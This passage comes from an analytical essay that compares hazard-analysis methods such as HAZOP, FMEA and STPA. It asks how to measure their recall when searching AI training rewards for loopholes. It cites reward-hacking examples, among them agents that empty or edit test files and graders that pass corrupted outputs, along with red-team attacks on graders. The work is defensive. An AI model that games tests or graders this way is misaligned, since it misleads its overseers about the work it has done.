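Low overlap between analysts' findings can support opposite conclusions. Shebl concluded that FMEA is not a reliable way to identify failures, because its results depend on who takes part. Sauro argues that agreement may not be the goal, since evaluators with different perspectives find more problems between them. Which conclusion is right depends on whether the findings that only one analyst reported are real.

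In the flight-booking test, the four evaluators' lists contained 61 distinct entries after Sauro and colleagues merged duplicates. Of these, 20 appeared on at least two lists and 41 on only one. They then removed 23 of those 41, which were design suggestions or observations rather than problems. The remaining 18 single-list entries were real problems, and made up nearly half of the final 38.

The evaluators were therefore both unreliable and complementary. Keeping only the findings that at least two of them reported would have removed all 23 false alarms, but also 18 real problems.

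The value of that trade depends on what the list is for. Prasad and colleagues had a Claude judge and a GPT judge label the same 1,258 agent runs, and both labelled 681 of them as reward hacking. Requiring both judges to agree is sensible when the aim is to count exploits, because a false alarm would inflate the count. An analyst looking for loopholes before training is more concerned with missing one, because nobody will check a loophole that a consensus rule has removed from the list, while a doubtful finding that stays on it can be scripted and scored, usually with little effort.

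So evaluators should check the unshared findings and then pool the lists. Pooling gives the hospital 83 possible failures instead of 50, but takes 84 hours of staff time instead of 42. It does not resolve the conflicting risk scores, the strongest part of Shebl's criticism, so a hospital that can address only five failures would still choose a different five depending on which team it asked.

The pooled list is unlikely to be complete either. For the flight-booking test, Chao's formula gives 38 + ¾ × 18² / (2 × 7), or about 55 problems. By that estimate, the four evaluators together found 69% of them.

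Disagreement also sets an upper limit on recall, without relying on the assumptions behind capture-recapture. If all 83 failures on the hospital teams' lists were real, each team missed at least 33 of them, so neither can have had a recall above 60%. For the defence contractors' final lists, the limits are 87% and 89%.

### When analysts agree because they miss the same things

The defence contractors had many reasons to agree besides thoroughness. They worked from the same user requirements and under the same safety standard. Both used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects, and their key analysts had comparable experience. They spent 344 and 350 hours on three related safety tasks. Such similarities help analysts find the same hazards but also lead them to overlook the same ones. The estimated total of 46.9 hazards, which implies that the contractors together missed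 only about one, does not account for these shared oversights.

Analysts who agree perfectly when using HAZOP can still miss hazards that have already hurt people. Accident records are one way to find these missed hazards. In Suokas's study, HAZOP's validity was only 71%, compared with a coverage of 89%.

*HACKTRACE* shows the same problem in reward hacking labels. At first, Jiang and colleagues asked the AI judge to examine only runs that passed the visible tests or changed them. A second model later agreed with the labels on 95.9% of 107,035 runs from an earlier pool. When they audited the runs that the first screen had left out, they found failed attempts to cheat, such as runs in which the agent emptied test files without writing a solution. Judging these groups in full added 8,413 shortcuts, about a quarter of the final total. Agreement between two judges therefore can't show how many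 shortcuts are in runs that neither was shown.

Reward analysts could easily produce a similar gap. Suppose a reward has 20 loopholes. Twelve involve the tests and appear in published catalogues of coding hacks, and the other 8 involve the call cost, the project history and the handling of training data. Two analysts prepare by reading the same catalogue. Each finds 11 of the 12 catalogued loopholes and none of the others, and 10 of these are the same. Their overlap is 83%, higher than the 76% for the defence contractors' final lists. Capture-recapture estimates a total of 12.1 loopholes, although the reward has 20 and each analyst's recall is 55%.

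An evaluator can make this less likely by choosing analysts with different backgrounds and preparing them differently. One might know the training code, another the history of reward hacking, and a third the users' needs. Their findings will probably overlap less, and an evaluator who treats agreement as the measure of quality would wrongly count that against the method.

### Copies of one language model

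Language models make it easy to produce many analyses of the same reward. However, 20 lists from one model are not independent, because every run has the same training and tends to interpret the reward in the same way. If one run misses that discarding invalid tool calls can change what an agent learns, another is likely to miss it too.

Capture-recapture underestimates the number of loopholes when two analysts' chances of finding each loophole rise and fall together. For two people, the covariance between those chances can be positive, zero or negative. Two runs of the same model with the same instructions have the same chance of finding any given loophole, so the covariance is the variance of those chances across loopholes, which is never negative. The estimate is therefore too low unless every loophole is equally easy for the model to find.

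Suppose a reward has 20 loopholes, and a model has a 95% chance of finding each of ten easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of ten hard ones. The table compares a second run of this model with a run of a different model that has the same average recall. The different model also has a 95% chance of finding each of ten loopholes and a 5% chance of finding each of the rest, but its ten easy loopholes are five that the first model finds easy and five that it finds hard.

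| | Second run of the same model | Run of the different model |
|---|---|---|
| Average found by each run | 10 | 10 |
| Average shared | 9.05 | 5.0 |
| Found by at least one | 10.95 | 15 |
| Estimated total | 11.05 | 20 |

The evaluator would conclude from two runs of the same model that the runs had found 99% of the loopholes, when they had found 55%. The two lists would overlap by about 83%, which looks like strong confirmation. If the model's answers had no randomness, the lists would be identical and the estimated total would equal the length of one list, however many loopholes the model had missed.

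The different model in this example is a favourable case because its strengths are unrelated to those of the first. Real models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, including the same descriptions of reward hacking, so they probably miss some of the same failures too. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this overlap for reward analysis. An evaluator could test it directly by planting loopholes and comparing how often two models miss the same ones with how often they would if their misses were independent.

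Giving each copy of a model different instructions may help to some extent. An evaluator could give one copy the HAZOP guide words, ask another to work through the training code, and tell a third to imagine how an agent might avoid work. This changes where the model looks but can't supply knowledge it lacks. It is safer to pool all of one model's runs into a single list and compare that list with one from a person or a different model.

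Repeated runs by the same analyst measure how consistent that analyst is. Shebl had planned to ask the hospital teams to score the same failures a second time, but the staff could not spare the time, and they might have remembered their first answers. A fresh copy of a language model has no memory of the previous run. If its list changes substantially between runs, a designer who relies on a single run will miss loopholes that the same model could have found.

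## Structured methods compared with unstructured ones

Several analysts usually find more failures than one, whatever method they use. A structured method is worth its extra paperwork only if it finds more than the same people would find thinking freely for the same number of hours. Researchers have seldom tested this, and most studies compare one structured method with another. Of the human studies below, only the requirements inspection experiment by Porter and colleagues included a group that worked without a procedure.

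### Free reading, checklists and scenarios

Porter and colleagues ran the experiment with 48 graduate students and then repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Teams of three inspected two software requirements documents, one for a water level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. Each reviewer had two hours per document. The researchers' own inspection had found 42 faults in the first document and 26 in the second, none of them planted, and they scored each team by the share of these it reported.

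Ad hoc reviewers received only a general classification of faults, such as missing functions and inconsistent information. Checklist reviewers received detailed questions based on the same classification. Each reviewer in the scenario teams followed a procedure for one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

| Method | Students: average found | Students: inspections | Professionals: average found | Professionals: inspections |
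|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 37% | 13 | 26% | 4 |
| Checklist | 33% | 8 | 16% | 4 |
| Scenarios | 51% | 11 | 38% | 4 |

Scenario teams had a detection rate 15 percentage points higher than ad hoc teams among the students and 12 points higher among the professionals. The published summary reports gains of 16 and 17 points because it compares scenario teams with the ad hoc and checklist teams combined. The choice of method had a statistically significant effect in both populations. However, the professionals' figures are uncertain because each method had only two inspections per document, and the gain over ad hoc reading was 19 points on one document and 6 on the other.

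Checklists provide some structure, but checklist teams did no better than ad hoc teams, and among the professionals they did significantly worse. Porter and colleagues argue that checklist questions are too general and give reviewers no strategy for answering them, whereas a scenario sets specific tasks that someone else can check. For the coding agent's reward, a checklist question would be "Can the agent tamper with the tests?", and a scenario step would be "List every file the scorer reads, and mark those the agent can write to."

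HAZOP takes analysts through every part of a reward in order, like a scenario, but its guide words are at least as general as checklist questions. The experiment therefore gives little indication of whether HAZOP would do better than free analysis.

The scenario teams also divided the work, while every member of an ad hoc or checklist team looked for everything. Some of the scenario teams' advantage may come from this division, which a brainstorming team could copy without adopting any other structure. A single analyst would not benefit from the division.

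Reviewers given a narrow assignment still seemed to notice other problems. The scenarios addressed fewer than half of the faults, but the student teams that used them found slightly more than half on average, so they must have reported some faults outside their assignments. The comparison does not include false alarms, so the scenario teams could have been more or less precise than the others.

### Three safety methods on three systems

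*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared FMEA with fault tree analysis (FTA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In FTA, analysts start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. In STPA, they treat accidents as failures of control, so they draw the system's control loops and ask when each control action, or its absence, would be dangerous.

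The participants were 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system. The groups had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours for each analysis. The researchers counted the software safety requirements that each group identified.

| | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
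|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Average share of requirement types covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

All the differences in recall were statistically significant, although each average comes from only three group results. STPA groups found 36% more than FMEA groups in total but only about 10% more per minute. The STPA groups used nearly all of the two hours, so they may have found more without the time limit.

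Recall here means the number of requirements a method found divided by the total reported across all three methods. The three averages add up to 100%, so either no two groups found the same requirement in the same system, or the total counts shared requirements more than once. In the second case, three groups that each found every requirement would each score 33%. The experiment supports a ranking of the three methods for beginners, but it cannot show how much any of them missed, or whether students with no method would have done worse.

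### HFMEA against a looser method

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared HFMEA, a health-care version of FMEA, with the structured what-if technique (SWIFT). In SWIFT, which is closer to brainstorming, a facilitator takes the group through a process and asks questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?"

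The setting was a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups each applied one method. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. Both groups worked on the same day with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

| | HFMEA | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 6 hours, including half an hour for lunch | 2 hours |
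| Risks found | 72 | 61 |
| Risks found per working hour | 13.1 | 30.5 |
| Risks that the other group also found | 16 | 17 |
| Risks that partly matched the other list | 14 | 11 |
| Risks missing from the other list | 42 | 33 |

SWIFT produced more than twice as many risks per hour as HFMEA. The HFMEA group spent some of its time scoring risks and deciding which needed further analysis, so the difference in search speed was probably smaller. Potts and colleagues considered SWIFT less effective because HFMEA found more risks and more serious ones. Of the 12 risks that the HFMEA group rated most serious, none had a full match on the SWIFT list and seven had no match. But those ratings came from the HFMEA group, which did not give a high rating to two of the three risks that the SWIFT group considered most important.

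The low overlap is weak evidence that the methods find different risks. If a partial match counts as half, the two lists share about 21% of their distinct risks. Shebl's two hospital teams both used FMEA, and their lists shared only 20%. Groups using the same method can therefore differ about as much as these groups did using different methods.

Potts and colleagues estimated by capture-recapture that the service had 190 risks, which would mean that HFMEA found 38% of them and SWIFT 32%. The estimate counts each partial match as half a match. Counting them as full matches would lower the estimate to about 150, and counting them as non-matches would raise it to about 260.

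Both groups missed problems that earlier safety work had identified. They said little about communication with family doctors and other services, a major concern in earlier investigations, and never mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles. The task diagram covered only work under the service's direct control, so both methods left out other work from the start.

Someone in the HFMEA group raised the problem of patients who do not understand their treatment, but the group never recorded it because it did not fit the procedure. An analyst in free brainstorming would have written it down. A structured analysis of a reward should therefore include a place to record findings that don't belong to any part of the formula.

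### Second reviews and studies with one method

*Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), a case history from the oil and gas industry, compares the results of real HAZOP reviews with those of a structured what-if review by people with "cold eyes", meaning reviewers new to the project. Both reviews followed a procedure, so the comparison doesn't test structured against unstructured review. New reviewers may also notice things because they are new, whatever method they use, so a fair comparison of the two methods would need a second HAZOP by new people.

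Studies of a single method can show how much its users miss, but not whether they would miss less without it. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen examined STRIDE, a method for finding security threats, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*. Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through a system and check each part for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For each kind, a catalogue of "threat trees" lists specific threats to consider.

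The study involved 57 master's students. In the main part, 41 of them formed ten teams and analysed an online newspaper system, spending an average of 25 person-hours per team. Average precision was 81%. Average recall was 36%, but the median was 26%. One team pulled up the average by finding 53 of 55 threats, though it also raised 15 false alarms, more than any other team. The least successful team found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more time did not find significantly more threats.

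The scoring makes these figures hard to compare with unstructured analysis. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in STRIDE's catalogue, and counted an applicable entry as missed if the team had not mentioned it. Recall therefore measured how much of the catalogue a team had covered, which is closer to Suokas's coverage than to validity. If a group using unstructured analysis had taken part, any real threat it found outside the catalogue would have lowered its precision.

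*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) does compare two approaches, but both are forms of STRIDE.

### A program against human HAZOP teams

A program can apply guide words to every part of a design without skipping any. Comparing its output with a human team's gives some idea of how much the procedure achieves without the team's knowledge. *Fluid property reasoning in knowledge-based hazard identification* (Heino, 1999) describes such a test of AutoHAZID, a program that traces faults through models of chemical plant equipment. Groups of three or four process-safety experts compared its output with human HAZOP reports on sections of five plants by matching scenarios, which usually consist of a fault and its consequence.

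| Plant section | Scenarios in the team's report | Share that AutoHAZID also found | Share of AutoHAZID's output that was incorrect | Share of its output that was correct and interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 25 | 36% | 51% | 10% |
| Trichloroethane storage | 15 | 33% | 67% | 29% |
| Propane rectification | 23 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| Separation | 18 | 53% | 47% | Not assessed |
| Benzene storage | 42 | 50% | 17% | 27% |

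The benzene result is unreliable because the program and the human team worked from very different descriptions of the plant. In the other four cases, AutoHAZID found between a third and three fifths of the team's scenarios, and between 31% and 67% of its own output was wrong. Potential commercial users had told the developers that finding 25% would make such a tool worth selling. However, Heino warns that the useful findings were hard to pick out among the incorrect and uninteresting ones.

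The errors show where the procedure needed more knowledge. When a heat exchanger lost its cooling water, AutoHAZID reported that the exchanger could overheat, although engineers normally design exchangers to withstand that temperature. The program could work out that the temperature would rise but not whether the rise mattered. A program that applied guide words to a reward without calculating the amounts would make similar mistakes. For example, it might report that an agent can gain 0.01 reward by making one fewer tool call, even though that gain is too small to affect training.

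AutoHAZID missed 10 of the 15 trichloroethane scenarios. In one, water could freeze in a scrubber and block the vapour system, which the program could not identify without some knowledge of the fluid. Heino estimates that the program would have found two of the 10 with better fluid modelling. It left out several others because their consequences lay outside the section of the plant it was analysing, and the evaluators had set it to ignore faults without consequences.

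The reference set for these scores is the human team's list. The scores do not measure how much the guide words helped the team, because nobody had similar engineers analyse the same plants without them.

### Systematic changes against free attack

The closest comparison involving AI rewards uses programs and language models instead of human analysts. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Shreshth Rajan examined graders, the programs that decide whether to reward an AI agent's results. The graders came from a set of scientific tasks in which the agent submits results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps.

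The systematic method, called mutation, used a program to corrupt correct outputs by rescaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows, cutting off data, or replacing values with constants, infinity or "not a number". The program produced 780 altered outputs for 40 tasks and ran each through the real grader. Like HAZOP guide words, these changes form a fixed list that applies to every task, and some correspond to MORE, LESS and PART OF.

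The free attacks used a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one-shot attacks, the model tried to write a solution that would pass without doing the task properly, once with only the information an agent would have and once with the tests as well. An "agentic red team" had an hour per task to work out how the grader behaved, build an imitation of it and try at least three kinds of attack. It could not read the tests or tamper with the grading.

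| Method | Tasks examined | Tasks with a loose grader or a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation | 40 | 5 |
| One-shot attacks | 67 | 1 |
| Agentic red team | 61 | 0 |

None of the one-shot attacks succeeded on the five tasks with loose graders, and the red team scored zero on the four it finished. One loose grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when every location was "not a number". Another accepted a map whose values the program had multiplied by 1.34.

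Mutation starts with the right answer and tests whether the grader rejects a damaged copy, while an attacker has to produce an acceptable output without being given the answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that systematic search is five times better. An agent that can produce the map to within a factor of 1.34 has already completed most of the task, so some loose graders may offer few shortcuts. They are still loopholes because they reward wrong answers.

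Mutation also misses some failures that free attack can find. The one successful one-shot attack was on a task about decoding data stored in DNA. The grader generated its secret text from a fixed random seed, so the attacker's program could regenerate the text without decoding anything. Because the program's output was correct, mutation, which damages correct output, could not have exposed the problem. Using both methods makes sense, particularly since mutation needed no language model.

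### What the RL-STPA evaluation tested

*RL-STPA* adapts STPA to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, divide the agent's task into phases, and test each phase under disturbances such as wind or faulty sensors. They use the failures to identify unsafe actions, change the training or the reward, and repeat the process.

The researchers tried this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They divided its mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. They published results for obstacle avoidance, with 20 flights per condition.

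| Condition | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree, wind of 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree, wind of 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% |

The decline with stronger wind is clear overall, but 20 flights are too few to distinguish 55% from 40%. The calm flights around one tree are the most relevant to reward specification, because all of them succeeded even though the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. The researchers responded by changing the reward to penalise breaking this limit. They also planned extra training in wind, but did not publish results for the retrained drone.

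The evaluation shows that people can follow the method and that it can reveal a gap in a reward, but not that it finds more than ordinary testing, because no second group tested the same drone without it. An engineer who plotted the drone's distance from the tree, or flew it in wind, would have seen the same problems.

No one appears to have published a controlled trial of a structured enumeration method on reward functions. Lyu and colleagues come closest. They predict which of a judge's known loopholes a model will exploit during training, but they do not compare ways of finding loopholes.

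### A fair trial on rewards

A trial could compare HAZOP with free analysis on two rewards, such as the coding agent's reward and a written rubric for a customer service agent. An evaluator would plant loopholes in both rewards, choosing them without either method so that the trial doesn't repeat the problem with the STRIDE scores.

Analysts would work alone, so that dividing the work doesn't inflate HAZOP's results. If the evaluator wants to test teams, the free-analysis teams should also divide the analysis of the reward among their members. The evaluator should assign analysts to methods at random, because the more able volunteers could all choose the same method. Differences between analysts can be large. The most successful STRIDE team found a share of the threats seven times as large as the least successful team's.

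The structured and unstructured groups need the same amount of training. While the structured group learns the guide words, the other could practise finding loopholes in a sample reward, and both should read the same examples of reward hacking. Both groups also need the same total time, including the time HAZOP analysts spend filling in their tables. Recording the time of each finding would show whether a method that is behind after two hours catches up after six.

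In a simple crossover, every analyst would use both methods, one on each reward, with half the analysts starting with HAZOP. This removes much of the effect of differences in analysts' ability. But analysts who start with HAZOP may silently go through its guide words in the free session. Porter and colleagues avoided this problem by never moving a team from scenarios back to a less structured method. A reward trial could use the same rule with three groups.

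| Group | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Free throughout | Free analysis | Free analysis |
| Switch | Free analysis | HAZOP |
| HAZOP throughout | HAZOP | HAZOP |

Half of each group would start with the coding reward and half with the rubric, so that a difference in difficulty between them would not favour either method. Suppose average recall rises from 30% to 34% between sessions in the group that never uses HAZOP, and from 30% to 42% in the group that switches to it. About 4 points of the second group's gain would then come from practice and the other 8 from HAZOP.

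This protection requires many more analysts. If recall has a standard deviation of 12 points between analysts and a correlation of 0.5 between one analyst's two sessions, a simple crossover would need about 14 analysts for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Comparing the change in the first two groups would need about 48, as many as a trial in which each analyst works only once, and the third group would add to that. If the budget covers only 14 analysts, the evaluator could run the simple crossover and report the first session separately, because the guide words cannot have influenced free analysis in that session.

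Finally, the people who match findings should not know which method produced them. The two researchers who compared the HFMEA and SWIFT lists had watched both workshops, and their first judgements agreed with a kappa of only 0.48. When matching depends this much on judgement, even a slight preference for one method could affect the result.

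## Checking old analyses against later accidents

Chemical plants and hospitals keep records of what goes wrong, and many also keep their safety analyses. An evaluator can use the recorded incidents as a reference set and check what share of them an earlier analysis listed. Suokas called this share validity. If no analysis exists, the evaluator can only judge whether the method would have led a team to the cause. Nobody planted these failures, so the score avoids the main doubt about seeded loopholes, but accident records distort it in other ways.

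### What four methods would have found

In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 incidents from a data bank. They used the descriptions to identify what had contributed to the incidents, then judged which contributors an analysis of the whole plant would have found. They considered HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (in which a team asks how an operator could get each step of a procedure wrong) and the management oversight and risk tree (a standard chart of possible lapses in safety controls and management).

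Overall validity was 0.55, so by this estimate the methods would have missed nearly half of the contributors. Validity was 0.66 for physical causes, 0.49 for human ones, and 0.33 for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the process state were the hardest to identify. For management and information, Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to produce general entries more often than entries specific to the incident. An entry such as "inadequate supervision" fits many accidents, so the 0.33 figure depends heavily on how readily vague entries are counted as matches.

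These figures are assessors' judgments of what the four methods would have found, since nobody applied the methods to the seven plants for this test. They are therefore not comparable with the 71% that Suokas had measured for HAZOP against actual accidents.

The weak results outside the physical equipment fit a criticism by Nancy Leveson, a proponent of the rival method STPA. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that the assumptions about accident causes behind HAZOP and other old tools are no longer complete. In reward specification, the closest counterpart to the equipment is the formula, and data-handling failures like Cursor's discarded training examples occur outside the formula.

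### Two hospital teams and three years of incident reports

Shebl and colleagues used four methods to test the failure lists from the two hospital teams whose FMEAs shared only 17 failures.

| Test | What the researchers compared with the FMEAs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | A flowchart by a researcher who had spent two weeks with ward pharmacists and two days in the laboratories | The main steps were the same |
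| Content validity | Comments from staff who had not joined the teams | Three of 56 people replied, and one named missing failures, such as not checking for allergies |
| Criterion validity | 22 incident reports about the two antibiotics | The teams had listed the type of failure in 13 |
| Construct validity | The mathematical properties of the risk score | Multiplying the ratings is not valid |

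Only the criterion test uses a record of real failures. The researchers retrieved 52 reports and excluded 30, including those about children and dialysis patients. The teams had anticipated 59% of the remaining incidents (95% interval 39% to 77%). In seven of the nine incidents they missed, a patient did not receive a dose. In the other two, the drug chart gave the wrong route for the medicine.

Omitted doses were the most commonly reported failure, yet neither team listed them. Additional people with similar experience might have missed them too. A set question could have helped, because applying the HAZOP guide word NO to the step "give the drug" leads directly to a missed dose.

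Recall also depends on whether failures are counted by incident or by type. The teams missed nine of the 22 incidents, but these were of only two types, omitted doses and wrong routes. If the 13 incidents they anticipated represented eight types, for example, recall would be 80% by type and 59% by incident. Counting by incident gives more weight to common failures, which is useful to a hospital but makes recall a weaker measure of how thoroughly the teams searched.

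The reports ran from January 2006 to January 2009, and the teams began work in 2009, so the incidents were not truly "later" ones. Staff could have remembered some of them, so 59% may overstate how well the teams would have predicted new failures. The omitted doses could also have been known when the teams began. Shebl and colleagues suggest giving FMEA teams incident reports and audits to work from. This would probably improve the teams' lists, but evaluators could then no longer use the same reports to test them.

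The teams also rated risk higher than the staff who reported incidents. Those staff rated the harm as none or minor, while the teams mostly gave the matching failures severity scores from 5 to 7 out of 10. The teams expected most failures at least once a month, but reporters typically expected similar incidents about once a year. Shebl and colleagues suggest that reporters had seen the actual outcome, whereas the teams may have imagined the worst. The difference in frequency could also arise because staff report few of the failures that occur. The teams' estimates could then be closer to the truth than the database.

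The objection to the risk score is that its ratings are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than one of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. In the FMEA row for the coding agent, the ratings were 6, 4 and 8. Raising the second by one point adds 48 to their product, while raising the third by one point adds 24.

### A distillation unit checked at start-up

In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) followed a unit from its first drawings until it began operating. It belonged to the Danish company Grindsted Products and separated methanol, which is flammable and poisonous, from another product. The researchers defined *completeness* (recall) as the proportion of potential sources of risk that an analysis finds. They also proposed a version weighted by expected loss, in which missing one likely explosion can count for more than missing ten small leaks. They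 defined *discrimination* (precision) as the proportion of identified sources that later prove real.

The team applied several methods in turn, including a hazard tree, which is a checklist drawn from about 2,000 accident histories. The table gives the cumulative share of about 200 significant hazards that someone could have identified from the drawings.

| Methods applied so far | Hazards found |
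|---|---|
| HAZOP | 35% |
| HAZOP and action error analysis | 99% |
| The above and the hazard tree | 99.5% |
| The above and checks by the safety officer | 100% |

The last figure is 100% because the researchers assumed that all the methods together had found every hazard. Commissioning, the testing before normal operation, then revealed about 20 more that were not visible in the drawings. These reduced the completeness of the whole programme to about 90%, and would put HAZOP alone at about 32%. Discrimination was also about 90%. Taylor and colleagues called their work a "Half Term Report" because only several years of operation could show whether the analysis had succeeded. Each hazard found in those years would lower all the completeness percentages.

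The methods in the table ran in a fixed order, and each received credit only for what the earlier ones had missed, so the table does not show that action error analysis is nearly twice as good as HAZOP. HAZOP was also done before the operating procedures were available. The team could examine a valve that failed open, but it had little reason to consider one that an operator had left open in the previous step. A reward analyst who works before anyone has written the data-handling code would have a similar gap.

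Commissioning revealed that a single fault in the control system could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel at any time and release boiling methanol. The team had already noted this as a general problem, but the written action was ambiguous, and other safety changes made the matter seem less urgent. The team had also considered that the condenser might block, but had not thought this serious because they expected the cooling water to be warmer.

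An evaluator should record such cases separately as "listed but not resolved", because counting them as found credits the search and counting them as missed holds the analysis responsible for an accident it might not have prevented. The valve was also on the boundary of the plant under analysis, where the researchers had particular trouble with omissions. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have not investigated.

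### What accident investigators find in old analyses

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates serious chemical accidents, and its reports often refer back to earlier hazard analyses. *Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses* (Kaszniak, 2010) reviews such cases. Companies had used these analyses voluntarily for over 30 years, and US rules had required them for certain processes since the early 1990s, but the 2009 conference version of the paper reports that continued misapplication left some hazards undetected and others unappreciated.

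Only the undetected hazards are failures of recall. A more recent list of ten common shortcomings, *PHAs common misses significant risks* from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, is similarly mixed. It includes poor hazard identification, but half of its items concern documentation or follow-up.

These reviews help explain how analyses fail, but they can't show how often, because they include only plants that had accidents. They leave out plants where the team found a dangerous valve and replaced it before it caused an accident.

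Tew and Bridges (2017), consultants at Process Improvement Institute, state in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* that most analyses cover less than 10% of the hazards during start-up, shutdown and online maintenance. Their firm also holds that if a HAZOP covers those phases and has a competent leader, expert members and up-to-date documents, any accident that later occurs can be found in the HAZOP report. The firm sells such analyses, and it could attribute any missed accident to an unmet condition. In a fair test, reviewers would decide which HAZOPs meet the conditions before anyone reads the accident reports.

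### How accident records distort the score

Later accidents can be a poor test of a good analysis, because designers may have eliminated the hazards it found. At Grindsted, the designers adopted all the team's recommendations. Suppose they had eliminated all 200 hazards on the list and left the 20 that weren't on it. Every later accident would then come from an unlisted hazard, and validity would be zero even though recall was 91%.

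Usually some repairs fail or never happen. If r is the true recall, f is the share of listed hazards that designers remove, and all remaining hazards are equally likely to cause accidents, the expected validity is

r(1 − f) / (r(1 − f) + 1 − r)

If an analysis has a recall of 90% and four fifths of the hazards it lists are then removed, its validity is only 64%. An evaluator can reduce this bias by using accidents at similar plants that did not receive the repairs. Taylor and colleagues proposed checking completeness against case histories from similar plants and the plant's own operating record.

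Hindsight, by contrast, probably raises the score. Someone who knows that a mechanic left a valve closed can easily choose the guide word that leads to it. A team with only the original drawings would have to choose among hundreds of valves, and might run out of time or dismiss the possibility. The 0.55 in the Finnish study may therefore be too high, although assessors could also underrate a team by crediting only what the written procedure requires. To measure the bias, an evaluator could give the drawings of some plants to teams that know nothing of the incidents. If assessors predict that a method will find 55% of the contributors and the teams find 40%, the predictions are too high.

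Missing reports can make measured validity too high or too low. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a hospital's reporting system detected about 6% of the adverse events found by a systematic review of patients' records. In another study, spontaneous reports captured 1% of prescribing errors. If staff report every kind of failure at the same low rate, measured validity stays about the same but becomes less precise. If the rates differ, it can change a great deal. Suppose 200 failures occur, and a list covers half of them. If staff report 10% of the listed failures and 30% of the others, the record contains 10 listed and 30 unlisted failures, and measured validity is 25% instead of 50%.

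Even perfect reporting leaves out hazards that have not yet caused harm. A hazard that leads to an accident once in 1,000 years of operation has about a 7% chance of appearing in ten years of records from seven plants. These rare hazards may include the most destructive ones. Near misses can help because they are more common than accidents. In *The quality assessment of safety analysis*, Rouhiainen (1990) used critical incidents as well as accident descriptions to look for deficiencies in a safety analysis, and ranked the deficiencies by the consequences of the incidents.

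### Published reward hacking cases as a test

An evaluator could apply this design to reward hacking by collecting published cases and recreating each reward as it stood before training. Analysts would receive the scoring code, the environment, the data handling and the designer's intent, but not the outcome. The evaluator would then check whether the analysts' lists contain the behaviour the system learned. This is better than asking assessors whether HAZOP would have found that behaviour, because the analysts have to find it themselves.

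However, the materials can reveal the failure to the analyst, because published accounts usually describe the parts of a system that matter to the exploit. A one-page summary of the Cursor case might mention that the developers discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and an analyst would wonder why it included that detail. In the complete training code, the same rule could be one line among thousands. The evaluator therefore needs the original files, which developers seldom publish.

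Published cases have the same gaps as accident records. If a developer restores the original tests before scoring, no agent will earn reward by editing them, so the developer will have no such exploit to report. Other exploits go unnoticed, and companies may keep some private. DeepMind's collection shows what can happen, but nobody knows how many rewards or unreported exploits it represents.

Famous cases would also inflate the score, because analysts may recognise them, as they may recognise reused loopholes. Suppose an analyst recognises and lists 12 of the 20 cases in a test, and finds 3 of the 8 unfamiliar ones. The overall score is 75%, but recall on the unfamiliar cases is 38%, with a 95% interval from 14% to 69%. The lower figure better predicts recall on a new kind of reward, although it is imprecise and obscure cases may be harder than average.

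The method itself can also reflect knowledge of the accidents used to test it. A checklist item about deleted tests, for example, was probably added because earlier agents deleted tests. The evaluator should score a method only on cases that became public after it was finished. If a language model does the analysis, the cases should also be newer than its training data, since the model can't reliably identify which ones it has seen. HAZOP's guide words are much older than these cases, but the people who interpret them may have read about the cases.

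Developers could avoid most of these problems by saving a dated list of findings and a copy of the reward before each training run. They could then compare the list with the exploits that appear during training. An evaluator can also run a scripted behaviour against the old copy of the reward to confirm that a loophole the developers repaired was real. The equivalent check in a chemical plant would be too dangerous, because it would mean reinstalling a faulty valve to see whether it causes an accident.

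## Experiments that predict exploits before training

To turn a dated list of findings into a test, the evaluator sets the rule for recognising each loophole, then records a prediction that could turn out wrong. After training, they compare the prediction with the exploits found by detectors that did not influence the reward.

The experiment also needs a simple baseline, such as predictions made from a list of known hacks. If an analyst correctly predicts that a coding agent will edit its tests, but anyone who had read the list would have predicted the same, the result is little evidence for the analyst's method.

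No published study appears to have tested the findings of a HAZOP or FMEA team in this way. In the experiments below, researchers start with loopholes or weak tests they already knew about and predict which ones a model will exploit during training, how soon, or how much harm this will do.

### Fourteen tricks and seven judges

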